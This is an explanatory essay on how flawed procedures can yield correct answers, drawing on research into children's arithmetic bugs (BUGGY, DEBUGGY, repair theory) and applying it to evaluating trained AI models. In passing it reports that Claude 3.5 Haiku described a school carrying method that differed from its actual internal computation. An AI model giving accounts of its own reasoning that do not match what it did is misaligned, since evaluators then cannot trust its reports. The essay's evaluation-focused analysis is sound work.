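# Finding flawed procedures behind a trained model's correct answers

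## What a flawed procedure with correct answers is

A flawed procedure is a systematic method that gives correct answers to some problems of a given kind and wrong answers to others. The education literature calls it a bug. A child or a model can follow a flawed procedure and still answer correctly for a long time, because it gives the same answers as the correct method on the problems that come up. Researchers have studied such procedures in schoolchildren's arithmetic since the 1970s, and the same difficulty now arises with trained AI models, which developers judge largely by how many answers are correct.

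A child doing written subtraction might subtract the smaller digit from the larger in every column, whichever is on top. For 58 − 23, the child calculates 8 − 3 = 5 and 5 − 2 = 3 and correctly writes 35. For 53 − 28, the child does the same two calculations and again writes 35, but the right answer is 25 because the units column requires borrowing a ten from the column to the left.

Each of these subtractions is an item, meaning one question or task in a test. The answer 35 for 58 − 23 is a false correct, meaning a right answer that comes from a flawed procedure. The second subtraction, 53 − 28, is an exposing item for this procedure, meaning an item on which it gives a wrong answer. Anyone who knows the procedure can predict the exact wrong answer, which is the procedure's signature error.

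The procedure in this example is common. Brown, Burton and colleagues (1977), in *Aspects of a Theory for Automated Student Modelling*, an early report on diagnosing pupils' errors by computer, noted that it gives 14222 for 15300 − 9522 instead of 5778. VanLehn (1985), in *Arithmetic Procedures are Induced from Examples*, listed 78 subtraction bugs, and this one was the most frequent in a sample of 1,147 pupils. It was the only bug for 103 of them, and another 12 had it along with at least one other.

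A wrong answer can come from a slip rather than a flawed procedure, or bug. A slip is an occasional error by a person or model that is otherwise following its usual procedure, as when a child who knows the correct method writes 7 − 2 = 4. Slips can occur on any item, whereas a flawed procedure produces errors whenever the same kind of item recurs. *Repair Theory* (Brown and VanLehn, 1980) sets a demanding standard for saying that a pupil has a certain bug. The claim must predict both which problems the pupil will get wrong and the digits of the wrong answers.

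Now suppose that the child's worksheets contain no borrowing until spring. The child gets full marks all winter, and then the marks collapse because the problems have changed, although the child is doing nothing differently. On the winter worksheets, "larger minus smaller" always gave the same answer as "top minus bottom", but in spring it no longer does. A distribution shift is a change like this one, between the kinds of problems a model was trained or tested on and those it is later given. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022), a machine learning paper, notes more generally that features which predicted well in the training data may become irrelevant or misleading elsewhere.

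False corrects also occur in classroom data. In *Catching The Correct Answer Trap*, Imran and Bulathwela (2026) used 20,964 pupil responses to fifteen mathematics questions, each with the pupil's explanation. Human raters had marked 343 of them, about 1.6%, as correct answers with flawed reasoning. One item, (−8) − (−5), accounted for 138 of the 343. Some pupils subtracted 5 from 8, noticed the negative signs, and wrote −3, which is correct. The same rule fails on (−5) − (−8), where the answer is 3. Imran and Bulathwela call this a coincidental correctness path, and two items with such paths accounted for 71% of all the cases. The equation 2y = 24 has no such path, and hardly any pupils solved it with flawed reasoning. The 1.6% may well be an underestimate, since the raters could judge only what pupils wrote down.

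### How often an ordinary test hides one

How long a flawed procedure stays hidden depends on what share of the items expose it. Suppose the items are three-digit subtractions in which the top hundreds digit is the larger and every other digit is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9. In the units column, the top digit is at least as large as the bottom one in 55 of the 100 possible pairs, so the probability that the column needs no borrowing is 0.55. The same is true of the tens column. Smaller-from-larger gives the right answer only when neither column needs a borrow, which happens on 0.55 × 0.55, or about 30%, of the items. Luck doesn't raise that figure, because whenever a column that needs a borrow gets the right digit by chance, as with the 5 in 53 − 28, the column to its left is wrong.

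A child with this bug will therefore average about 6 out of 20 on a mixed test. A teacher can tell from the mark that something is wrong, but not what, and could easily mistake the bug for general weakness in arithmetic.

Procedures that fail less often are harder to notice. VanLehn's list includes several that go wrong only when the pupil has to borrow from a zero. On 103 − 45, some pupils change the zero to a nine but don't take one from the hundreds, and write 158 instead of 58. On 203 − 178, others add ten to the units but leave the zero alone, and get 35 instead of 25. In VanLehn's sample, 64 pupils had this second bug, alone or combined with others.

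Among the three-digit items above, the units column needs a borrow with probability 0.45 and the top tens digit is zero with probability 0.1. So 0.45 × 0.1, or 4.5%, of the items expose a procedure that fails only on borrowing from a zero in the tens. The chance that a random 20-item test contains no such item is

(1 − 0.045)^20 = 0.955^20 ≈ 0.40.

If they made no slips, four in ten pupils with such a bug would get every item right. Another 38% would meet exactly one item that exposes the bug and score 19, which looks the same as a single slip. The mark would therefore give a teacher no cause for concern in more than three out of four cases.

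If a share p of the items exposes a flawed procedure, a test of n random items misses it with probability (1 − p)^n. In the borrowing-from-zero case, a teacher would need 66 random items to bring that risk below 5%. A single item chosen to require borrowing from zero, such as 503 − 145, exposes the flaw, so the choice of items matters much more than their number.

The formula can mislead someone who relies on it in two ways. First, the value of p depends on the pool of items the tester draws from, and the pool in later use may be quite different. If the pupil who writes 158 for 103 − 45 worked at a till and gave change from five-dollar notes, every sum would be 500 minus a price in cents. If all last digits of the price were equally likely, nine sums in ten would require borrowing from a zero, and the pupil would hand back a dollar too much each of those times. The share of items that expose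 the flaw would rise from 4.5% to 90% with the same procedure.

The other problem arises when p is zero in the test pool. Then (1 − p)^n equals 1 for every n, so a million items are no better than twenty.

### Why nobody can look up a model's procedure

Someone reading a calculator program's code can find the lines that handle borrowing in subtraction, but a neural network, the kind of model behind current AI systems, has no such lines. It uses a very large collection of numbers, called weights, to turn an input into an output through a long series of simple operations such as multiplication and addition. The weights start out random. Training gives the network an example, measures how far its output is from the desired one, shifts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times.

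Developers choose the examples and the measure of error, but the method the finished network uses to get from a question to an answer emerges from training, and nobody writes it down. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) likewise says that people design the rules of training, that the behaviour emerges from training, and that no human can easily read the resulting web of connections.

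If two procedures give the same answer to every item in a test, any score based only on the answers will be the same for both, so a high score can't show which one a model uses. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, created this situation deliberately. They trained 270 small networks to label strings of brackets true or false. Two rules fit the training labels. The counting rule labels a string true if it has as many opening as closing brackets. The nesting rule also requires that no bracket closes before it has opened. The string (()) passes both rules and (() fails both. The string )( passes the counting rule but fails the nesting rule, and the researchers kept all strings of that type out of the training data.

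All 270 networks reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings of the familiar type. The researchers then tested them on 1,000 strings of the excluded type, and the networks fell into three groups. Some labelled nearly all of these strings false, as the nesting rule requires, and others labelled nearly all of them true. A small third group judged the strings by the first bracket alone. This is odd because the first-bracket rule misjudges half of the false strings in the training data, so these networks cannot have relied on it there. They followed it only on unfamiliar strings. Networks with one layer never learned nesting, while the results for networks with two or three layers varied with the training settings and the random starting point.

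More training data of the same type would not necessarily have settled the matter. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, worked on the same bracket task with a theory of learning in which the log odds of ending up with solution A rather than solution B are roughly

n·ΔL + Δλ·log n.

Here n is the number of training examples and ΔL is the amount by which B's average error exceeds A's. The quantity λ measures how precisely the weights must be set for a solution to work, and Δλ is B's value minus A's. If both solutions fit the data equally well, ΔL is zero, so the first term is zero for any n. The choice then depends on λ, which has no connection with the rule the designer intended. The formula describes an idealised learner, and Wang and Murfet present its match with ordinary training as a hypothesis with some support.

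Machine-learning researchers use "underspecification" for the general condition in which one training process can produce many models that score equally well on held-out data (data of the same kind, set aside for testing). *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) reports that models that looked equivalent in testing behaved very differently in use, in practical systems for medical imaging, language, genomics and predicting clinical risk from health records.

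Some language models make an error much like the child's. In *Can LLMs subtract numbers?*, Jobanputra, Walter and colleagues (2025) gave eight pretrained models (models trained only to continue text) problems of the form a − b. Three of them, Qwen3-8B, Gemma-2-27B and Llama-3.1-70B, were almost perfect when a was larger than b but scored below 5% when a was smaller. An evaluator who tested these three only on problems with positive answers would have passed them all. A frequent error was to give the right number without its minus sign, as if the model had subtracted the smaller number from the larger. The missing sign explains nearly all of OLMo-2-13B's errors on problems with negative answers, because its accuracy rose from 4% to 96% when the researchers ignored the sign. Qwen3-8B's rose from 4% to only 37%, so it must have been making other errors too. Versions further trained to follow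 instructions scored between 88% and 100% on the same problems, so the finding applies more to pretrained models than to the ones most people use.

### Guessing, memorising and lack of skill

A model can get correct answers without a correct method for reasons other than a flawed procedure, and an evaluator who confuses these causes will look for the wrong evidence. Lucky guessing is the easiest to distinguish. A model that guesses will get about half of true-or-false items right but almost no three-digit subtraction problems, and its errors follow no rule, so seeing ten of its answers doesn't help predict the eleventh.

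Memorisation is a more serious rival explanation with language models, because their training text contains many worked sums. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) raises the possibility that a model adds by recalling huge tables of sums, but reports finding actual computation inside the model. New numbers can test for memorisation. A child who has memorised that 58 − 23 is 35 gets no help from it on 57 − 24, whereas the child who subtracts the smaller digit from the larger in each column gets both right. A test on held-out items, the usual safeguard in machine learning, therefore detects memorisation well but misses a flawed procedure that is correct on items of that kind.

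Lack of skill means that the child cannot reliably do the steps, for instance because they do not know what 13 − 8 is. Teachers tend to suspect this first. Brown and colleagues thought they were often wrong, because in their experience pupils were remarkably good at following procedures but followed the wrong ones. *Errors in Children's Subtraction* partly supports this view, attributing many errors to incorrect strategies rather than misremembered number facts. In over 1,500 problems done by ten-year-olds, its model of such strategies accounted for about two-thirds of the errors that were not number-fact errors. The model did not explain the remaining third, so the line between a bug and general unsteadiness is not always sharp. The distinction still matters for teaching, because practice can cure unsteadiness but rewards a bug if the problems never expose it.

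### The evaluator's task

An evaluator judging a trained model before its release is in much the same position as the teacher. The evaluator usually knows the correct procedure, or at least the right answers to a set of items, and may know something about the training data and so about which items it covers. The evaluator doesn't know which procedure the model is using.

An evaluator has three kinds of evidence about a model's procedure. Answers are the easiest to collect, and an evaluator can gather more of them than a teacher can, since a model can work through thousands of items in an afternoon. Many models also write out their reasoning, but the written steps need not be the ones that produced the answer. When Anthropic researchers examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, they found one path that estimated the rough size of the sum and another that fixed the last digit. When they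 asked the model how it had got 95, it described the school method of carrying the one. Finally, the evaluator may be able to inspect the network's internals, which a teacher cannot do with a student. In March 2025, this took Anthropic a few hours of human work for a prompt of tens of words and captured only a fraction of the computation.

The evaluator has to decide from this evidence whether the model will still be right on the items that its users will send. This means judging which procedures remain possible, how often each would fail on the new items, and how much harm a wrong answer would do. The evaluator can approve the model for a particular use without knowing which procedure it follows, provided that every procedure still possible gives acceptable answers there. If two of them disagree on items that users are likely to send, the evaluator has to test further, restrict the model's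 use or send it back for more training.

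## What studies of schoolchildren found about hidden procedural errors

In the mid-1970s, John Seely Brown and Richard Burton, at the research company Bolt Beranek and Newman, wanted a computer tutor that could work out what a pupil was doing wrong. A program that could only subtract correctly could mark answers right or wrong, but to diagnose a pupil's mistakes it also had to subtract incorrectly in the ways children do.

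Brown and colleagues wrote out arithmetic as a procedural network, which breaks a skill into subprocedures and records how they use one another. Subtraction, for example, uses one step to set out the numbers and another to work through the columns. The column step uses borrowing, which has its own steps for finding the column to borrow from and dealing with a zero there. The researchers then attached an average of two or three faulty versions to each correct subprocedure. They could switch on one faulty version, leave the rest unchanged, and run the whole procedure on any problem to see what a pupil with that fault would write.

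People are bad at mentally predicting the effects of a bug. Brown and colleagues noticed that people tend to think of one sample problem and forget the other places where the faulty step is used. The researchers' network produced more than twenty different wrong answers to 15300 − 9522 alone.

To diagnose a pupil, the program tries each faulty version, and combinations of them, on problems the pupil has already done and keeps those that reproduce the pupil's answers. A list of candidate procedures, each precise enough to run on any item, is called a bug library. The program can't find a fault that nobody has put in the library. For example, if the network for addition leaves out the step of copying down the problem, the program will never detect that a pupil writes nines and later misreads them as sevens.

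### Two pupils with hidden rules

One pupil in the 1977 report gave these answers: 41 + 9 = 50, 328 + 917 = 1345, 989 + 52 = 1141, 66 + 887 = 1053 and 216 + 13 = 229. The first and last are correct, and the other three are each 100 too large. The pupil carries properly but never resets the carry. In 328 + 917, the units make 15, so the pupil writes 5 and carries 1. The tens make 2 + 1 + 1 = 4, which is right. The pupil then adds the same 1 again in the hundreds column and gets 13 instead of 12. Brown and colleagues suggested that a child might do this by counting carries on their fingers and forgetting to fold the fingers back.

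This bug has no effect on the sum of two two-digit numbers, because a carry from the units can only go to the tens column. The bug therefore stays hidden while a class is still on two-digit sums. With two three-digit numbers, it gives a wrong answer whenever the units column produces a carry, which happens 45% of the time if all digits are equally likely.

The other pupil had a teacher who thought for much of the school year that his arithmetic was random, and at first the researchers thought so too. His answers included 923 + 481 = 114 and 27,493 + 1,509 = 28,991. The researchers found the pattern by noticing how many ones he wrote. Whenever a column came to ten or more, he wrote down the 1 he should have carried and dropped the units digit. In 923 + 481, the units give 4, the tens make 10 and give 1, and the hundreds make 13 and give 1.

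The rule was hard to see because he got easy sums such as 17 + 8 right, possibly by counting up on his fingers, and because the bug also appeared in work other than addition practice. One word problem asked for the length of a trip when a family had driven 2,975 miles and had 1,828 to go. He correctly chose to add but got 3,191 instead of 4,803. The teacher saw only the final answer and concluded that he had trouble with word problems as well. In multiplication he worked down the columns as if adding, and again kept only the carry digit, so 68 × 46 came to 24. A network of procedures in which addition and multiplication share a carrying step can account for the carrying errors in both with a single fault, and for his column-by-column multiplication with a second one.

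Even a teacher who looks for a specific fault can pick the wrong one. In an example from the same report, Max subtracts 284 from 437 and gets 253. The teacher tells him he forgot to take one from the 4 when he borrowed. But Max has the smaller-from-larger bug, so he has never borrowed and has no idea what the teacher means.

### Teachers who settled too early

To give teachers practice, Brown and colleagues turned the network into a game called BUGGY. The computer simulated a pupil with one bug and showed the player a problem that this pupil had got wrong. The player could set the pupil any problems they liked. When they thought they had found the bug, they described it in words and then had to answer five new problems exactly as the pupil would.

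One team of teachers tried to work out the procedure behind a simulated pupil's answer, 17 + 5 = 13. They tried two more problems, and the pupil answered 15 for 18 + 6 and 23 for 43 + 79. The teachers announced that when a column reached ten or more, the pupil added the carry digit to the units digit and wrote down the result. On this theory, 7 + 5 = 12 becomes 1 + 2 = 3, and the 1 from the tens column goes in front to make 13. The theory fits all three answers, but it failed on the first problem of their test, 21 + 39. It predicts 51, but the pupil answered 15 because its procedure was to add up all the digits in the problem.

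A collision occurs when two different procedures give the same answer to an item, and this team had met three in a row. When adding a single digit to a two-digit number requires a carry from the units column, these two procedures collide only if the tens digit is 1, as in 17 + 5 and 18 + 6. If the teachers had tried 27 + 5, they would have predicted 23 and the pupil would have answered 14. An item on which two procedures give different answers is a separating item for those procedures.

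Brown and colleagues saw the same habit in other players. One player, a student teacher, set problems such as 23 + 6, which gave 236, and concluded that the pupil wrote the bottom number after the top one. The player therefore answered 812 to 8 + 12. The correct answer under the bug was 128, because the pupil always wrote the single digit last. Every problem the player had set had the shorter number at the bottom, so both rules gave the same answers.

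Such players feel they are testing a theory, because each new problem could in principle prove it wrong. But problems modelled on the first example tend to share whatever feature made the two procedures agree there, and in that case ten more would add nothing. An evaluator runs the same risk when they see a strange answer from a language model and try a few close variants of the question. Brown and colleagues recommended always keeping at least two hypotheses in mind and choosing problems for which they lead to different answers.

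They also measured whether playing the game helped. Twenty-four education students at Lesley College in Cambridge, Massachusetts, played in pairs for about an hour and a half and took a ten-item test before and after. Each item showed four worked sums with errors, and on seven of the ten items a single bug explained all four. On those seven items, the students gave a full explanation in 55 of 168 cases before the game and in 75 afterwards, which was still fewer than half. The number of explanations that the sums on the page contradicted fell from 27 to 13. No comparison group took both tests without playing, so some of the gain may have come from practice with the test.

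Some pairs of bugs can't be told apart from a pupil's answers, however well the problems are chosen. For example, one pupil might leave the carries out when adding each column, then count them and write the count at the front. For 298 + 169, the columns give 3, 5 and 7, there are two carries, and the answer is 2357. Another pupil might write each carry to the left of the next digit instead of adding it, so that the 9 in the tens column becomes 19. This also gives 2357, and Brown and colleagues reported that these two bugs always produce the same answers. A teacher can predict the pupil's marks without knowing which bug it is, but to explain the mistake, the teacher has to watch the pupil work or ask how they got the answer.

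### Lessons and tests that never expose the rule

Sometimes teaching material hides a bug. In *Towards a Theory of Impasse-driven Learning*, VanLehn (1987) traced one subtraction bug to the two-column problems, such as 65 − 19, that all the sampled pupils' textbooks used to introduce borrowing. In these problems, the column to borrow from is both the next one to the left and the leftmost one, so a pupil can't tell which description is the rule. A pupil who learns "borrow from the leftmost column" will get every two-column problem right, but will write 166 for 365 − 109, where the answer is 256. Six of the 375 pupils with diagnosed bugs in the sample did this.

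Stanley Erlwanger's 1973 study *Benny's Conception of Rules and Answers in IPI Mathematics* describes a pupil who got through years of a course using rules of his own. Benny, who was twelve, was working through Individually Prescribed Instruction, in which pupils studied booklets at their own pace and moved on after scoring about 80% on a test. His teacher considered him one of the best pupils in the class. When Erlwanger interviewed him, Benny converted fractions to decimals by adding the top and bottom numbers and inserting a decimal point, so 2/10 became 1.2 and 5/10 became 1.5. To add decimals, he added the digits as whole numbers and gave the result as many decimal places as the two numbers had in total, so 0.3 + 0.4 became 0.07. The same rule about decimal places is correct for multiplication, so he got 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 right.

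With a pass mark of 80%, a pupil can pass while using a flawed rule, as long as it fails on no more than a fifth of the items. Benny had noticed that the answer key accepted only one form of an answer, such as 1/2 but not 2/4, so he thought many of his rejected answers were right but in another form. Erlwanger studied only one child, so the case can't show how common this is, but it does show that a pupil can keep a flawed rule even after the answers it produces are marked wrong.

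Decimal comparison is a cleaner example, with much more data. Many children judge that 0.45 is larger than 0.6 because 45 is larger than 6. Researchers call this rule "longer is larger". When both decimals have the same number of digits after the point, as with 0.45 and 0.62, comparing them as whole numbers always gives the right answer, so a test made up only of such pairs can't detect the rule, no matter how many pairs it includes.

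Lauren Resnick, Pearla Nesher and colleagues described this rule in *Conceptual Bases of Arithmetic Errors* (1989), a study of children in the United States, Israel and France. They also found children who chose the shorter decimal, for instance because they knew that hundredths are smaller than tenths. These children compare 0.6 and 0.45 correctly but get 0.736 and 0.62 wrong, while children who use "longer is larger" do the reverse. A test therefore needs both pairs in which the longer decimal is larger and pairs in which the shorter one is, or some children with a flawed rule will get full marks.

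The Australian researchers Kaye Stacey and Vicki Steinle built a test on this principle and gave it to more than 3,000 pupils over several years. Mainly younger children followed the "longer is larger" rule, and it became less common with age, but some pupils still chose the shorter decimal as the larger well into secondary school.

### How many pupils had a bug

Burton later wrote DEBUGGY, a program that took a pupil's answers to a subtraction test and searched the library for a bug or set of bugs that reproduced them. Brown and Burton's published data from 1978 covered about 1,300 pupils and 20,000 test items. In *Error Patterns*, Orey (1987) gives the figures as 1,325 pupils and a 15-item test, and describes a library of 110 single bugs and 20 compound ones.

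*Felicity Conditions for Human Skill Acquisition* (VanLehn, 1983) gives the fullest breakdown. It covers a main sample of 1,013 tests and a smaller study in which 67 pupils took two matched tests on consecutive days, with no teaching in between. VanLehn also analysed the smaller set by hand. The counts of individual bugs pool all 1,147 tests, so they include those 67 pupils twice.

| Diagnosis | DEBUGGY, main sample | DEBUGGY, two-day study | By hand, two-day study |
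|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 98 | 14 | 14 |
| Correct method with slips | 198 | 41 | 61 |
| One or more stable bugs | 340 | 35 | 34 |
| Switching between bugs during the test | not detectable | not detectable | 14 |
| No diagnosis | 377 | 44 | 11 |
| Total tests | 1,013 | 134 | 134 |

About a third of the tests in the main sample showed a stable bug, and slightly more than a third got no diagnosis. The share with bugs depends heavily on when pupils take the test. In the two-day study, which tested third graders late in the school year, about a quarter of the tests showed a stable bug. According to VanLehn, the figure was over half early in third grade, because the tests included problems the children had not yet learned to do, so they had to improvise.

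The bugs DEBUGGY found often occurred in combination. It diagnosed 375 tests and found 134 different sets of bugs, 99 of which occurred only once. VanLehn describes a pupil who skipped over zeros when borrowing and took from the next column instead. The same pupil also wrote the repeated digit as the column's answer whenever the top and bottom digits were equal. Neither bug alone could explain all of the pupil's answers.

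If bugs can be combined, a program with enough of them to choose from might be able to explain any set of answers. The library had grown to 103 bugs by the end of the study, which makes 5,253 possible pairs before counting larger sets. Brown and VanLehn thought that chance matches were very unlikely, because a bug had to account for the answers to an entire test. This requirement is good protection against chance matches when a bug affects many items, but much weaker when it changes a single answer, since a slip could do the same.

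### Pupils who switch between bugs

The two-day study found that most of the children's bugs did not stay the same from one day to the next, unlike bugs in a computer program. Of the 67 pupils, 35 used the correct method on both days, with or without slips. Only three had the same bugs both times. Another 12 got stuck at the same kinds of step on both days but got past them in different ways, and 13 got stuck at some step on one day but not on the other. VanLehn could not make sense of the remaining four.

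Pupils also switched methods within a single test. VanLehn (1987) reproduces the test paper of one child who had trouble with where to borrow from. On three problems, the child added ten to the units without taking anything from another column. Later in the test, the child did two problems correctly. On seven of the remaining problems, the child borrowed from the leftmost column. For 365 − 109, these three methods would give 266, 256 and 166.

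VanLehn proposed that the child had a stable gap in the procedure and filled it differently each time. This is the central idea of repair theory, in which pupils who reach a step they can't carry out improvise a way past it. This explanation fits the 12 pupils who got stuck at the same steps on both days, but not the 13 whose difficulties came and went. VanLehn counted those 13 and the four unclassified pupils as unexplained.

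Switching makes it risky to rely on a single problem to expose an error. The child just described would have answered some three-column borrowing problems correctly, so a test with only one of them might have missed the error. Later statistical models estimate this kind of inconsistency.

### The pupils nobody could diagnose

In *The Trouble With Error Patterns*, Orey and Burton (1992) criticised this line of work most directly. (John K. Burton is not the Richard Burton who worked on BUGGY.) They said that the diagnostic programs for subtraction had failed with about half of the children analysed, and blamed the programs' reliance on answers alone. They also compared error patterns with a clinical approach that uses more than the answers, found no relationship between the two, and judged the clinical approach better for diagnosing children.

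The figure of one half is higher than VanLehn's, but the difference may come from which children are counted. DEBUGGY gave no diagnosis for 377 of 1,013 tests, or 37%. Without the tests that had only slips or no errors, and so no bug to find, the failure rate was 377 of 717, or 53%. The model in *Errors in Children's Subtraction* accounted for about two-thirds of the relevant errors, but that figure isn't directly comparable with either because it counts errors instead of children.

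VanLehn's main reply was that most of the undiagnosed pupils had made too many slips for the program to identify their underlying procedure. The hand analysis of the same 134 tests supports this. It cut the number without a diagnosis from 44 to 11, and the largest change was the addition of 20 tests to the group with a correct method and slips. Another 14 were attributed to pupils switching between bugs, which DEBUGGY could not recognise. The human analysts did better because every problem on one day's test had a close match on the other day's, so they could check whether an error recurred. On other tests, some children seemed to give up halfway and use any easy method to finish, and several appeared to have copied from a neighbour.

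VanLehn pointed out a weakness in this reply. Unlike the DEBUGGY program, VanLehn was looking for evidence for a theory and might have hoped to find certain bugs, so VanLehn used the program's stricter diagnoses when counting bugs. The hand analysis shows that a longer test with repeated items could have produced many of the missing diagnoses, but the figure of 11 is probably optimistic.

Orey also argued in 1987 that children learn as they work, so their procedure may change during a test and make them look inconsistent. He noted that Young and O'Shea's *Errors in Children's Subtraction* reported a change of procedure in only two of 51 test papers. VanLehn found switching in 14 of 134. The studies used different tests and definitions, but both figures suggest that changes of procedure during a test account for a minority of the failures.

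There is less evidence for the claim that error patterns are unrelated to a child's wider understanding. In a thesis, Orey made the same comparison with five eight-year-olds, chosen for their error patterns, and found no clear connection between the two kinds of diagnosis. Five selected children are too few to rule out a connection. The thesis concluded, more mildly than the later article, that neither method describes a child fully and that a good diagnostic system should use both.

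The objection to using answers alone is stronger. Young and O'Shea reported that they needed the children's worksheets, with the crossings-out and borrowing marks, to work out what some children had done. Orey contrasted diagnosis from answers alone with Proust, a program that diagnosed errors in students' computer programs. A student's program sets out every step of the solution, so it gave Proust far more information than a column of final answers would.

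## Listing the flawed procedures a model might be using

To name the procedure behind a model's answers, an evaluator needs a bug library like the one DEBUGGY searched to diagnose pupils. The main drawback, as Langley, Wogulis and Ohlsson (1989) point out in *Rules and Principles in Cognitive Diagnosis*, is that somebody first has to find out which errors occur.

### Why each entry has to be a program

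A library entry must specify a definite answer to every item, including items nobody has set yet, because the evaluator compares these predictions with what the model writes. English descriptions are seldom precise enough for this. VanLehn quotes a player of BUGGY, a game with simulated pupils, who wrote that the pupil "does not like zero in the bottom". The pupil's actual rule was that any number minus zero is zero, which gives 20 for 47 − 20. Someone with only the player's description might expect a blank in the units column, or a 7, which would be correct. VanLehn noticed that players often passed the test at the end of the game, so they had clearly worked out the rule, but their descriptions had little recognisable connection with it.

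Writing a flawed procedure as a program removes the ambiguity. *MalruleLib* (Chen, Liu and Sonkar, 2026) does this for 101 flawed procedures from 67 publications on learning and mathematics education. Each entry has a program for the correct method, another for the flawed method, a set of tests, and a generator that produces problems from templates. The 498 templates include symbolic exercises and word problems, and can produce over a million items. The generator also makes sure that the problems expose the flaw. For a borrowing bug, it builds the two numbers digit by digit so that the right column requires a borrow.

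Chen and colleagues then used the library to test whether language models can predict a pupil's errors. They tested nine open models with 4 to 120 billion parameters. In one case, a pupil evaluates √(x² + 25) at x = 8 and gets 13 by taking the root of each term separately. The model has to predict this pupil's answer for the straight-line distance after a walk of 8 blocks east and 3 north. The flawed rule gives 11, while the right answer is about 8.5.

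| What the model had to do | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Solve the problem correctly | 65.7% |
| Predict the flawed answer from one example on the same template | 56.1% |
| Predict it from one example on a different template | 40.5% |
| The same, with the pupil's working shown | 46.5% |
| Predict it from a description of the flaw in words | 32.3% |

The models did worst when given a description of the flaw in words, so an evaluator shouldn't rely on a language model to make predictions from such a description. Part of the low score reflects ordinary weakness in mathematics, and individual models scored from 7% to 54% on this task. Stronger models would probably do better, but a short program gives the right prediction every time.

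The entries in this library come from studies of people learning mathematics. They are an easy place to start with a trained model, but models may not follow them.

### Errors the model has already made

The most direct way to find candidate procedures is to collect a model's wrong answers and look for a pattern, as Jobanputra and colleagues did with the missing minus signs. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026) reports a similar pattern in 6,600 graded outputs on mathematical problems. When the models still carried out the algorithm, their most common error was to give a number of the right size but the wrong sign.

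A library entry has to specify which signs will be wrong, and "sign error" doesn't. In the larger set of errors the researchers later collected, wrong minus signs outnumbered wrong plus signs by 1,037 to 491. A procedure that always wrote minus would produce no wrong plus signs. The evaluator would still have to find the condition that determines when the sign flips, or conclude that these errors are slips.

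Collecting errors also takes more problems as models improve. The researchers found enough errors in Qwen with 675 problems, but needed 4,050 for Gemma, which was more accurate. And if a flawed procedure gives the right answer to every problem in the pool, collecting errors won't reveal it.

### Steps missing from the correct procedure

An evaluator with no errors to study can start from the correct procedure and remove or change one step at a time. (Programmers similarly make faulty copies of a program to check their tests, a technique called mutation testing.) Brown and VanLehn developed this idea into repair theory, which tries to derive children's bugs from a few principles.

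Brown and VanLehn began with a list of rules for correct subtraction. One rule tells the pupil to borrow if the top digit is smaller than the bottom one, and another to write down the difference between the digits. If the borrowing rule is missing, a pupil working on 53 − 28 has only the difference rule for the units column, but can't take 8 from 3. This is an impasse, a point where the procedure calls for an action that the pupil believes is impossible. A computer program would typically stop there, but a pupil tries something simple to get past it, which Brown and VanLehn call a repair. The incomplete procedure and the repair together make a bug.

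| Repair | What the pupil writes for 53 − 28 |
|---|---|
| Skip the column | 3 in the tens column and nothing in the units |
| Give up on the problem | Nothing |
| Swap the two digits | 35 |
| Work it out by counting, and find nothing left | 30 |

Brown and VanLehn also assumed that pupils check the result of a repair and reject the repair if the result looks wrong. One of these checks forbids gaps inside an answer. It blocks several procedures that no pupil has ever used, but it also blocks the procedure in the first row of the table, which some pupils do use.

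Repairs are general habits, such as skipping a step or swapping two things, so the theory allows each of them at every impasse. This stops a theorist from inventing a special repair for each bug that is hard to explain, because any new repair would also produce predictions at all the other impasses, and many of those would be false.

A repair can lead to another impasse. VanLehn describes bugs that arise when pupils haven't learned to borrow from zero. On 207 − 169 (correct answer 38), such a pupil can't take one from the zero in the tens column. Skipping that step gives 48, and taking the zero from the one instead gives 58. The pupil might also abandon the borrow and return to the units column, but still can't take 9 from 7. Swapping those digits gives 42, and writing zero gives 40. One missing step therefore yields four candidates for the library.

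Removing rules freely also produces nonsense. A pupil who lost the rule for borrowing from an ordinary digit but kept the one for borrowing from zero would answer 2787 to 3075 − 1298, instead of 1777. Brown and VanLehn call this a star-bug, a procedure so absurd that expert diagnosticians agree no pupil will ever follow it. The name comes from the asterisk that linguists put before unacceptable sentences. A good theory must not generate any star-bugs, because a program that listed every possible procedure would include all the real bugs without explaining them. Brown and VanLehn excluded the borrowing example with the principle that a general rule can't disappear while its special case remains, since pupils learn the general rule first.

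With these restrictions, the theory generated 33 procedures. Researchers had already seen 21 of them in pupils, one was the correct method, one was a star-bug, and the other ten had not been observed. Three months earlier, only 16 of the 33 had been known bugs, so the theory had predicted some before anyone found them. But its 21 bugs were less than a quarter of the 89 on record. Brown and VanLehn could raise the number of known bugs it generated to 43 by triggering repairs under nine extra conditions, such as a zero on top. But they had chosen these conditions to fit the data, and didn't know how many star-bugs these conditions also produced.

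Star-bugs are considered absurd because of how children learn. Children learn ordinary borrowing some months before borrowing from zero, but a language model may not encounter them in that order in training, so an evaluator should put star-bugs low on the list instead of removing them. It is also unclear whether a neural network ever reaches anything like an impasse, since it produces an output for any input. Repair theory can still supply candidate procedures for a network, even if the network would have acquired them differently.

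### Gaps in the training examples

VanLehn's later work tried to explain where the incomplete procedures come from. In this account, pupils learn arithmetic mainly by generalising from worked examples, and the teacher's explanations only hint at what to generalise. If the examples fit two rules, some pupils will pick the wrong one. One result is the bug of always borrowing from the leftmost column. Another arises because the textbooks rarely included columns with two equal digits, so a pupil could conclude from the other examples that borrowing is necessary whenever the top digit is smaller than *or equal to* the bottom one.

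VanLehn compared this account with the common belief that pupils learn by being told. When teachers introduce borrowing, they usually talk about the "tens column". A pupil who relied on those words would always borrow from the tens column, even when borrowing for the hundreds. Nobody on the project had ever seen a pupil do this.

The theory predicted 49 bugs. Pupils had shown 25 of them, another 17 seemed plausible, and 7 were so strange that VanLehn counted them against the theory. The 25 were 33% of the 76 bugs on record, and by the same count the 1980 version of repair theory had covered 12. VanLehn also gave a generous estimate that 85% of bugs can be written as a small change to the correct rules using simple features, such as "the top digit is zero". This suggests that pupils could have learned these bugs from examples, but doesn't show that they did.

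Gaps in the examples can't explain every bug. Some pupils change a zero to a nine when borrowing but don't then take one from the next column. As far as VanLehn could tell, textbooks always teach these two steps together, so no pupil would have been taught only the first. VanLehn therefore kept deleted steps as a second source of bugs.

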